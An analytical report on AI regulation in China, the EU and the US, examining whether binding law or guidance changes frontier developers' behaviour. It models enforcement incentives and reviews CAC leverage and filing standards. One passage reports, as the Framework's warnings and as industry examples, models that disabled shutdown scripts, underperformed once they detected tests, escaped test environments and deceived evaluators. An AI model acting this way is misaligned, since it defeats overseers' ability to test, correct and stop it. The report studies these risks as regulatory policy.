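# Whether formal bindingness predicts regulatory bite for frontier AI in China, the EU and the US

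## What does it mean for a rule to bind, and for it to bite?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure before a model is finished, so laws often use the computing power used in training as a proxy and apply only above a threshold. Governments single these models out largely because of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example through AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. China, the European Union and the United States have responded to this risk in different legal forms.

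China relies mainly on guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (the Framework), now in version 3.0 (2026), covers AI risks in general and lists preventing loss of control among its principles. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. The EU has a statute, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with it. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), and binding rules come largely from the states. The main one for frontier models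 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53.

| Jurisdiction | Main text | Issuer | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, under CAC guidance | No |
| European Union | AI Act (rules for general-purpose models apply since August 2025) | European Parliament and Council | Yes |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | No, but it offers a way to show compliance with the Act |
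| United States, federal | No comprehensive AI statute | None | No |
| United States, California | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | California legislature | Yes |

The Chinese row is marked "No", although a document from a state committee can look like an order. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as "not a binding regulatory document", but said it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 comes from the same committee, and the aim stated in its preface, to build practical consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks, is not worded as a legal duty.

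China has binding AI rules of another sort. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must complete a procedure called filing, which includes a security assessment. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, the CAC has not rushed to add more binding law since it issued its rules on generative AI, and has kept up its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

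Some observers conclude that the Chinese guidance constrains developers more than Western law does, because officials control entry to the market and can apply pressure without citing a specific rule. Others reply that Chinese regulators use this power mainly for content control, meaning regulation of what a model or platform says, including political speech, rumours and obscenity. The two camps can easily misunderstand each other, because "strong regulation" can mean either a text with legal force or a text that changes what companies do. A country may have a lot of regulation that is strong in one sense and little that is strong in the other.

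### Bindingness

Bindingness is how far a text creates legal duties that a court or authority can enforce. The standard way of breaking the idea down comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, distinguish three dimensions:

- **Obligation**: the actor has a legal duty, so that its conduct is open to scrutiny under the rules and procedures of a legal system.
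- **Precision**: the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, authorizes or forbids.
- **Delegation**: third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Abbott and colleagues' model case of hard law is an act of the US Congress that caps emissions of some pollutant. It imposes a duty on everyone in the country (obligation), contains a number (precision), and can be interpreted and enforced by courts and agencies (delegation). Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. Abbott and colleagues rank combinations of the three by giving most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. A vague rule can still be hard law if somebody has the authority to fill it in. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade"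 and leaves courts to work out what that means.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the Sherman Act than to the emissions cap. They have real obligation and strong delegation, with enforcement by the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, but their wording is fairly general. The Code of Practice adds precision without adding obligation. SB 53 also scores high on obligation, and California's attorney general can take violators to court. The Framework has some precision, with appendices on grading risks and on managing AI agents, but it imposes no duty and gives nobody the authority to enforce it. The CAC has plenty of authority, but that authority comes from other laws, so it is missed when the Framework is classified by its text alone.

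Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition of legalization. If they had counted a rule as more legalized because people obeyed it, nobody could have used the concept to test whether legalization increases obedience. For the same reason, the definition of "binding" for AI rules has to exclude effectiveness for anyone to test whether bindingness predicts effect.

Abbott and colleagues also give an example, borrowed from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, in which a vague rule changes behaviour more than a precise one. Drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour will stay at 50 under a precise limit of 55, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40 if they understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Abbott and colleagues treat this as an exception, since vague wording usually encourages people to interpret a rule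 in their own favour. Defenders of the Chinese approach have more or less this exception in mind.

### Bite

Bite is the change a rule causes in what a developer does. Nobody can observe it directly, because there is no record of what the developer would have done without the rule.

The treaty literature contains closely related ideas. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces desired changes in behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, use the term "depth" for how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth differs from bite, which concerns the change a rule actually produces, so a rule can require a large change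 in behaviour and still have no bite.

A rule's bite is how much it changes what companies do, and people most often confuse this with compliance. Suppose a rule requires companies to do 1,000 hours of safety testing before releasing a model. Company A was already doing 1,200 hours and carries on, so it complies fully but the bite is zero. Company B would have done no testing but does 600 hours because of the rule, so the bite is 600 hours even though the company is in breach. A table of compliance rates would show Company A as the success.

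Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same low number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom put effort into agreements they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that the rules were easy to follow. A legislature that writes into law what the leading AI companies already publish will also see high compliance.

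A rule's baseline can make it easy to comply with. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, measured emission cuts against 1990 levels. The Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990, so Russia could count huge reductions that had already happened for other reasons. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* uses this example to argue that compliance rates may be misleading.

Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines for estimating what a company would have done without the rule, either the state of affairs when the rule arrived or a projection of the trend before it. Both are shaky for frontier AI, where practice changes within months. If developers were going to test more anyway, a comparison with the starting point overstates the rule's effect. If competition would have pushed them to cut testing, a rule that holds testing steady has bite, even though the same comparison shows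 no change.

Strictness and the size of fines are also distinct from whether a rule binds or bites. Strictness is how much a rule requires, and the maximum fine is the largest penalty a violator could face. Either may contribute to bite, but how much depends on what the company expects to happen if it ignores the rule.

### When a firm complies

Economists have a standard way to model that expectation. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary, start from someone who gains by breaking a rule and runs some risk of punishment. If the person is neutral towards risk, the punishment weighs as much as its size multiplied by its probability. For a company deciding whether to follow a safety rule, the gain from breaking it is the cost that the company saves. With one more term for pressure outside the law, the company complies when

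c < p(s + g)

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator notices and acts, s is the legal sanction, and g is the loss that officials can impose by discretion, for example by holding up an approval. Administrative discretion, the freedom of officials to decide whether, when and how to act against a company, thus enters the calculation beside the fine. The formula simplifies by using a single p. In practice a fine requires proof and procedure, while a delay may require only a doubt, so the two could have quite different probabilities.

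A company can comply with a rule that has no bite. If the company would run the tests for its own reasons, c is zero or negative, and it complies even when p is zero. The rule has bite only when c is positive and smaller than p(s + g).

The argument for the Chinese system is about g. The Framework carries no legal sanction, so s is zero, but a regulator that decides who may enter the market can make g very large. Critics mostly accept this, but their objection is about p. Officials may be quick to notice and punish forbidden speech, but slow or unable to notice a missing test for dangerous biological knowledge. Catastrophic risk depends on the value of p for missing tests of that kind, and a high p for political content does not raise it.

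An invented company helps to show the sizes involved. It has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, and a package of safety tests would cost it $100 million. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which comes to $1.5 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A regulator with discretion imposes no fine but holds up the launch of a new product for six weeks, and each week costs the company $200 million in sales that it never recovers, or $1.2 billion in all. The expected loss then depends on p:

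| Penalty | Full size | Expected loss at p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $15 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Six-week launch delay | $1.2 billion | $12 million | $120 million | $600 million |

The company runs the $100 million of tests when the expected loss from skipping them is larger than that. Under the EU fine this happens once p, the probability of the penalty, passes about 6.7%, and under the launch delay once it passes about 8.3%. An informal delay of a month and a half, with no legal sanction behind it, is therefore nearly as strong an incentive to test as the largest fine in the AI Act. If p is 1%, neither is enough to make the company run the tests. A low p can make almost any penalty ineffective. A $1.5 billion fine with a probability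 of 0.06% has the same expected loss, $900,000, as a $1 million fine with a probability of 90%.

A single Californian fine could never justify spending $100 million on a programme, but it could easily justify complying with a cheap duty. If publishing a document costs $300,000, a $1 million fine is enough as soon as p exceeds 30%. Small penalties can have bite where the law requires little, but that bite will be correspondingly modest. Downs and colleagues likewise find that deeper demands need heavier enforcement. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37%.

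A legislature can try to make up for a low p with a very high fine, but for a real catastrophe the fine would exceed anything a company could pay. Polinsky and Shavell give the textbook formula, in which the right fine for a harm h is h divided by p. With a harm of $1 billion and a 2% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $50 billion, the invented company's entire annual turnover. Companies' inability to pay such large fines is one reason Polinsky and Shavell give for punishing the dangerous act, such as keeping chemicals in a substandard tank, before any leak occurs. A rule against catastrophic risk has to work in much the same way, through duties to test, report or publish that a regulator can check before anything goes wrong.

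Discretion has a further weakness, which the simple formula hides. Officials make mistakes, or act for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule, and a company that followed the rule may suffer as well. What deters is only the difference between the two expected losses. Write a for the chance that officials wrongly clear a violator whose case they examine, and b for the chance that they wrongly punish a company that complied. Following Polinsky and Shavell's treatment of legal error, the condition becomes

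c < p(1 − a − b)(s + g)

Suppose officials examine 20% of launches and delay every violator they examine. If they never delay a company that ran its tests, skipping the tests carries an expected loss of 20% of the $1.2 billion a delay would cost, or $240 million. That is more than the tests cost, so the company runs them. But suppose officials also delay three out of four compliant companies they examine, perhaps because of something a chatbot said about politics. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of a delay only from 15% to 20%. The extra expected loss is $60 million, less than the tests cost, so the company skips them even though it has more reason to fear the regulator than in the first case.

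Uncertainty can also make people overcautious, so the case against discretion is not settled. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee on people who take excessive care for fear of being wrongly found at fault. A vague threat may push a company beyond the written guidance if extra safety work visibly lowers the chance of trouble, but if trouble is just as likely either way, the threat gives the company no reason to do more.

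### Four combinations outside AI

A text can have bite or be toothless, whether or not it is binding. International environmental agreements include examples of all four combinations, but they are an imperfect comparison for AI because states write these rules for themselves, while AI companies face rules set by governments.

The old whaling treaties were legally binding but did little to limit whaling. For most of their history, Raustiala reports, the total catch quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but whale populations crashed. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have far exceeded its quotas.

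The statement of forest principles that governments adopted in 1992 is a plausible example of a text that neither binds nor bites. Its full title begins with "Non-Legally Binding", and Abbott and colleagues note that states can make no legal claims under it. Texts that change nothing tend to attract few studies of their effects, and Abbott and colleagues do not measure the effect of this one, so its lack of bite is a presumption.

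The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, is binding and has had bite, but some of that bite came from outside the text. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland reported that they were not in compliance. The treaty's implementation committee had no direct means of forcing them to comply. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that was helping to pay for their phase-out of the chemicals, decided to withhold money for new ozone projects until the committee had approved each country's plan. Raustiala calls this decision critical, and by 1998 all five were moving towards full compliance. In the terms of the model, s was close to zero and the bite came from g, even though the treaty was binding.

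North Sea pollution is the best case for the view that guidance can outperform law. The countries around the sea made both binding and non-binding agreements, and the non-binding ones were far more ambitious. They set clear percentage cuts for major pollutants and, in Raustiala's judgement, were fairly effective. Governments later turned some of them into binding rules. The non-binding agreements were probably more ambitious because governments that worry about breaching a treaty insist on easy targets, and a pledge removes that worry. Raustiala suggests that non-binding commitments work best when somebody reviews progress regularly and at a high political level, and perhaps when the parties are liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny, but admits that the evidence for these conditions is not robust. China would meet the second condition poorly, so if the Framework has bite,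 the pressure probably comes from officials who can see what developers are doing and care about it.

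## How could guidance without legal force constrain a Chinese developer?

### What the Framework contains

Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 of the Framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, because the later text replaced general advice with more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, whereas Western laws on frontier models tend to classify them by training compute.

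Xinhua reports that the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, research institutes and companies all took part in drafting Version 3.0. Some firms therefore knew what to expect before it was published. Their involvement also makes it less likely that the text includes much that they would refuse to do.

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human prediction and control. The general principles name catastrophic risk, but only as something on which to "actively study" shared norms, and the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

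The text is more concrete on loss of control. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass its safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its capabilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports, in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

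AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have their own risk category and a nine-page appendix. TC260 warns about agents with excessive permissions, faulty plans, hijacked tools and corrupted memories. It also describes agents that start an unrequested cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal.

The guidelines for companies that develop models are much shorter, at about two of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. According to the summary by state broadcaster CCTV, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should, in general terms, build safety into every step of a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, and have internal procedures for finding, locating and handling problems. Version 2.0 already had more specific items. Geopolitechs mentions a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, checks of third-party tools for vulnerabilities,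 and logs and watermarks once a system is running, but a company could do all of these and still release a model that helps people build a biological weapon.

### The argument in three premises

The case for the Framework's practical force has three premises:

1. Officials hold strong leverage over developers.
2. Officials use non-binding texts as a yardstick when they exercise that leverage.
3. Firms expect this and adapt in advance.

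All three conditions have to be fairly likely. The hypothetical company in the earlier example runs its safety tests only if it thinks skipping them creates more than about an 8.3% chance of a launch delay. For a delay to happen, officials have to review the company's work on catastrophic risk, find that it falls short of the Framework's standard, and be willing to hold up the product. If the company thinks each step has a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the combined chance is 12.5% and it runs the tests. At 40% each, the combined chance is 6.4% and it does not. Moderate doubts about every step can therefore defeat the argument even if no step looks implausible.

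### What officials can do to a developer

Filing gives officials leverage over a product before it reaches the public. Under China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The company first tests its own model against a TC260 list of requirements, most of which concern content. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial branch, which examines them and can test the model itself. The file then goes to the national office, which can accept it, ask for changes or delay a decision. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

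The same rules let officials inspect a service after acceptance, and the provider then has to explain its training data and algorithms. Officials can also order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a fault or if the case is serious.

Officials can also summon a company's executives for a talk (*yuetan*), tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that a CAC summons is not a court proceeding and that the agency can act without one. In April 2021, the market regulator fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Three days later, it joined the CAC and the tax authority in summoning 34 internet companies. The agencies gave the companies one month to look for similar problems in their own businesses, and many published pledges to comply.

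Removal from app stores immediately stops a company from gaining new customers. In July 2021 the CAC ordered stores to take down Didi, China's largest ride-hailing app, days after the company had listed its shares in New York. Existing users could keep the app, but Didi could not sign up new ones. The CAC fined Didi about $1.2 billion a year later, and the app returned to the stores in January 2023, after about eighteen months. That was far longer than the invented company's six-week delay. The CAC cited a law on the collection of personal data, but it ordered the removal a year before it had established the full case.

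A company that wants to sell shares depends on officials too. In November 2020 Chinese financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and executives of its financial affiliate Ant Group. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Chinese companies that list abroad must now file with the securities regulator, and those that hold data on more than a million users must first pass a cybersecurity review.

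Computing power is scarce in China, so control over chips matters more there than elsewhere. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip made for the Chinese market, and the *Financial Times* later reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Officials can also withhold subsidies. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to subsidise AI developers, including Beijing, which offered vouchers for computing power in 2026.

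China's government can order companies to undo foreign deals even after they close. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that China tightened its rules on overseas deals in early June and opened investigations into Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad.

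### Two cases from 2026

The same Reuters story is the main source on a series of meetings that officials held with leading developers in mid-2026. The commerce ministry led the talks, the planning agency attended, and the companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. They discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters anonymously. Two said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones, and that the scope was still under discussion. Only one mentioned the harsher ideas of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The ministry, the planning agency and the three companies did not answer Reuters' questions. The meetings are fairly well sourced, but as of July they had not produced a decision.

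Officials later acted on the subject by introducing export controls on AI. By 29 October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, was explaining the controls and said they did not mean the end of open models. The sequence shows that officials can get the leading developers to meet about unreleased models before any rule exists. It is not known whether any developer changed its plans between the meetings and the controls.

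The other case began in September 2026, when the American company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that seven Chinese companies had been secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. Companies can train their own models on such answers, a practice known as distillation. Stan, writing for The Next Web, relays a report by The Information that the CAC summoned all seven and then opened an investigation of two, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It wanted to know whether Chinese users' data had reached Anthropic.

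The evidence here is thinner because all information about the investigation comes from one outlet's reporting, which The Next Web did not verify, and neither company had commented. Officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty.

The CAC's investigation focuses on DeepSeek and Moonshot, although Alibaba accounted for roughly four fifths of the traffic Anthropic reported. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges from seven companies, including more than 151 million from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot and about 12 million from DeepSeek. A reporter at The Information said the CAC chose DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. If that is right, a developer's risk of being investigated depended heavily on what a foreign company happened to publish. Developers would learn from this to avoid public embarrassment over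 data, but they would learn little about how much safety testing officials expect.

### Capacity and use

These levers show that officials can quickly impose a discretionary loss (*g* in the earlier model) that can easily exceed the cost of a safety programme. They do not show that officials use this power against catastrophic risk. Didi's trouble was about data, Ant's about finance and Alibaba's about competition. Officials unwound the Manus deal to keep AI technology in the country, and the reported CAC investigation concerns user data. None of these companies suffered because it had failed to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

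The meetings on foreign access come closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. According to AsiaOne, two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, and about the possibility that Washington would use it against China. Their worry was mainly about a dangerous capability in American hands. Limits on exporting Chinese models might keep dangerous capabilities from some foreign users, but they would do little to make those models safer inside China.

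A company that depends on Chinese officials for filing, chips and permission to list has reason not to annoy them about anything, including safety. But this encourages compliance only with demands that the company has noticed and believes officials care about. A company with limited staff will assign them to the demands that officials enforce most.

### Would officials want to use it?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that Chinese AI regulation is much softer than it looks. In her 2024 article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she finds that the rules give the Chinese public little protection. In her account, they mostly signal to industry that the state supports AI and help companies, local governments and other parties to coordinate. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage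 over Western ones, but may also leave regulation lagging behind the technology and allow accidents or even disasters.

The drafting of the 2023 rules fits her account. The first draft, published in April, would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. It would also have given them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 at the time. The final text, issued in July, called for "effective measures" to improve the data and dropped the deadline and the fines. It also exempted companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC weakened its own binding rules within three months of proposing them, which makes it harder to believe that it quietly enforces its non-binding guidance with great severity.

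Zhang's argument depends partly on the state's willingness to act, and the state has strong reasons to hold back. The Framework puts innovation first, and cities pay developers to come. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models bring China goodwill abroad, may win customers for its cloud companies, and undercut expensive American rivals while the United States restricts chip exports. An official who delays a leading model for safety reasons gives up some of these benefits and may have to justify the delay to colleagues whose job is to promote the industry. In the model, *p* is lower when the regulator has more to lose by carrying out a threat.

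But Zhang wrote before the Chinese leadership began to talk openly about losing control of AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* identify Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of this risk for AI specifically. They also doubt that Chinese leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a model may pursue goals its makers did not intend. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials have not made up their minds about it. A guest on the Sinica Podcast says the state weighs three concerns about models: their competitiveness, their effect on cybersecurity and whether people can control them.

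Chinese officials do not always put growth first. They accepted large commercial losses when they acted against Ant and Didi, two of the country's most successful companies. Zhang's book *High Wire* describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as volatile, with long periods of laxity and sudden crackdowns. This volatility may help the case for the Framework, because a developer that expects a crackdown after the first serious accident has a reason to put its safety work in order now, even if nobody is checking. That reason is only as strong as the developer's belief that its own model might cause the accident, or that officials would punish the whole industry for another developer's accident.

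### Models that never reach the gate

Filing applies to services for the Chinese public. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally indefinitely without filing it. It can also publish the model as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Whether officials have any influence over the model then depends on what else the company does.

| How a company uses its model | Does the filing duty apply? | Leverage that remains |
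|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or app for the Chinese public | Yes | All of it |
| Service only for customers abroad | No | Export controls, data rules, pressure on the company |
| Open weights for download | Probably not for the download itself; a public Chinese service built on it must file | Pressure before release, very little afterwards |
| Internal use only | No | Pressure on the company, if officials know about the model |

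This gap matters greatly for catastrophic risk. The self-improvement that worries TC260 would happen largely inside a developer, as its models help to design and train the next ones, before the CAC has any product to examine. TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models, and that a developer cannot repair every downloaded copy. Officials could punish the company after a dangerous release, but they could not recall the model.

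Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the leading developers, run large consumer businesses in China, and officials can put pressure on those businesses over a model that never went through filing. A small laboratory that publishes its weights and earns most of its money abroad would be harder to reach through filing, though it would still need chips and might one day want to list its shares.

Chinese officials and lawyers have noticed the gap. At a roundtable in May 2026, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, legal experts proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. According to AsiaOne, basic tools would need only a simple filing and more advanced ones a security review, while developers would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models to the public or could offer them only within China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight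 Models* likewise suggests that Beijing may introduce tiers. Such a system would restrict the release of the models that pose the catastrophic risk, but through a binding rule, and its supporters evidently do not think the existing guidance is enough.

### From guidance to yardstick

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the AI law institute of the China University of Political Science and Law, gives the clearest statement that regulators can use the Framework. In an interview that China's state media published two days after the release of version 3.0, CCTV asked him how a guiding document without mandatory force could lead companies to act. In the Chinese text, which a newspaper for overseas Chinese reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen answers that regulators can use the Framework as a ruler to measure companies, so companies should first meet it themselves. He adds that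 companies that follow it will gain credit with users. The English version, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is slightly more cautious, stating that regulators "may follow this guideline".

Wen is a scholar and does not speak for the CAC. He describes what regulators can do but gives no example of a regulator doing it. His remark is still evidence of what developers expect, since a compliance officer who watches state television will have heard the same message.

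The filing procedure gives better evidence that guidance without legal force can constrain a developer. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that also writes the Framework, published a technical document with basic security requirements for generative AI services. The document had no independent legal force, but it directed providers to assess their security against its criteria and submit the results when they filed, and officials made it the test for market entry. The national standard that replaced it in November 2025 is formally only recommended, so companies are in principle free to ignore it, but one that did would have a hard time filing a chatbot.

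The 2024 requirements also show what the Framework lacks. They contained items that a company could test and an official could check, and officials attached them to a procedure that companies could not avoid. The Framework mostly describes risks and recommends kinds of measures. An official who wanted to delay a model for failing to "prevent loss of control" would first have to decide what test the model should have passed, and the company would have to guess what that test was. Such guesswork makes the legal errors that weaken deterrence more likely.

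Some of the missing pieces are being developed. SESEC expected version 2.0 to lead to national standards for classifying and grading AI applications. TC260 has since set up a working group for AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* takes as a sign that standards may come faster. The same issue describes a new version of a safety benchmark, published in February 2026 by a think tank under the industry ministry, that focuses much more on frontier risks than the first version did. A regulator could make such a benchmark a condition for filing. TC260 also wrote guidelines in September 2025 for responding to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

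The Framework does little to constrain developers if nobody checks whether they follow it. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. His centre helped to draft the Framework, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also took part in the drafting, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The two accounts suggest that in September 2026 China had designed a system for checking companies against the Framework but had not yet built much of it. Until it does, enforcement is bound to be patchy, and a developer can reasonably expect officials to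 miss a weak safeguard unless something goes wrong in public.

### Do firms adapt in advance?

Chinese companies can adapt before anyone punishes them. In 2021, regulators summoned 34 internet companies, not all of which had broken competition law, and many promised changes within a month. But they had just watched Alibaba pay a record fine. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have faced a comparable penalty for failing to test for dangerous capabilities, so developers have to infer the risk of punishment from speeches, guidance and cases about other matters.

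Chinese developers have made some visible changes. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists corporate commitments among the main developments of the following months. More recently, Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, has pointed to public remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, both emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In autumn 2026, the Concordia AI newsletter covered the staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the offensive cyber use of Moonshot's model Kimi.

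Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 cannot have been a response to the published version 3.0 of the Framework, because the newsletter reported the release on 10 September, four days before TC260 published that version. Z.ai might still have reacted to version 2.0 or known the new draft. The newsletter reported ByteDance's department on 15 October and Kimi's curbs on 29 October, and those dates are at least consistent with the Framework having caused the changes.

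The order of events does not rule out other causes, and Moonshot had several other reasons to act. The CAC had reportedly summoned it in September and questioned its staff. Officials and companies had been discussing foreign access to advanced models since at least June, and new export controls were in place by the end of October. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts that AI agents had also escaped from test environments and broken into other systems, which would give any developer reason to examine its model's cyber abilities. Moonshot may have acted because of the Framework, the investigation, fear for its reputation or some mixture of these. If the investigation was the reason, officials influenced the company through informal pressure, and the Framework's text had little to do with it.

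The 2024 commitments are also hard to attribute to TC260's guidance. Western developers had made comparable promises at an international summit in Seoul that May, as had Z.ai, then known as Zhipu. Chinese companies that wanted to look like serious international competitors therefore had a reason to make the 2024 commitments regardless of what TC260 had written three months earlier.

Chinese companies' priorities are also evidence against a strong effect. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes an industry occupied mainly with American chip restrictions, filing requirements, content compliance, copyright in training data and rules for human-like AI companions. Officials hold up products over two of these, filing and content. Companies seem to focus on those two because they anticipate what the regulator will check before approving a product. They would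 give the Framework's pages on loss of control the same attention only if they saw the CAC ask about them when a model is awaiting approval.

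## Do Chinese regulators enforce against catastrophic risk or mainly against content?

Critics of the case for the Framework argue that officials' power changes only the behaviour that officials check. The chance that the regulator notices and acts (p in the earlier model) may be high for forbidden speech and close to zero for failure to test a model on pathogens.

The history of Chinese AI regulation supports the critics. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role. They did not expect this to change, although they saw more attention to weapons and loss of control. The contents of the pre-launch test and the record of what officials have punished help show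 whether that attention has reached enforcement.

### The pre-launch test

Since November 2025, the benchmark for filing has been the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the leading developers assessed against the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The filing company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them and updates it at least monthly.

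| Group of risks | Examples | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 7 | 140 |
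| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 2 | 40 |
| Total | | 31 | 1,130 |

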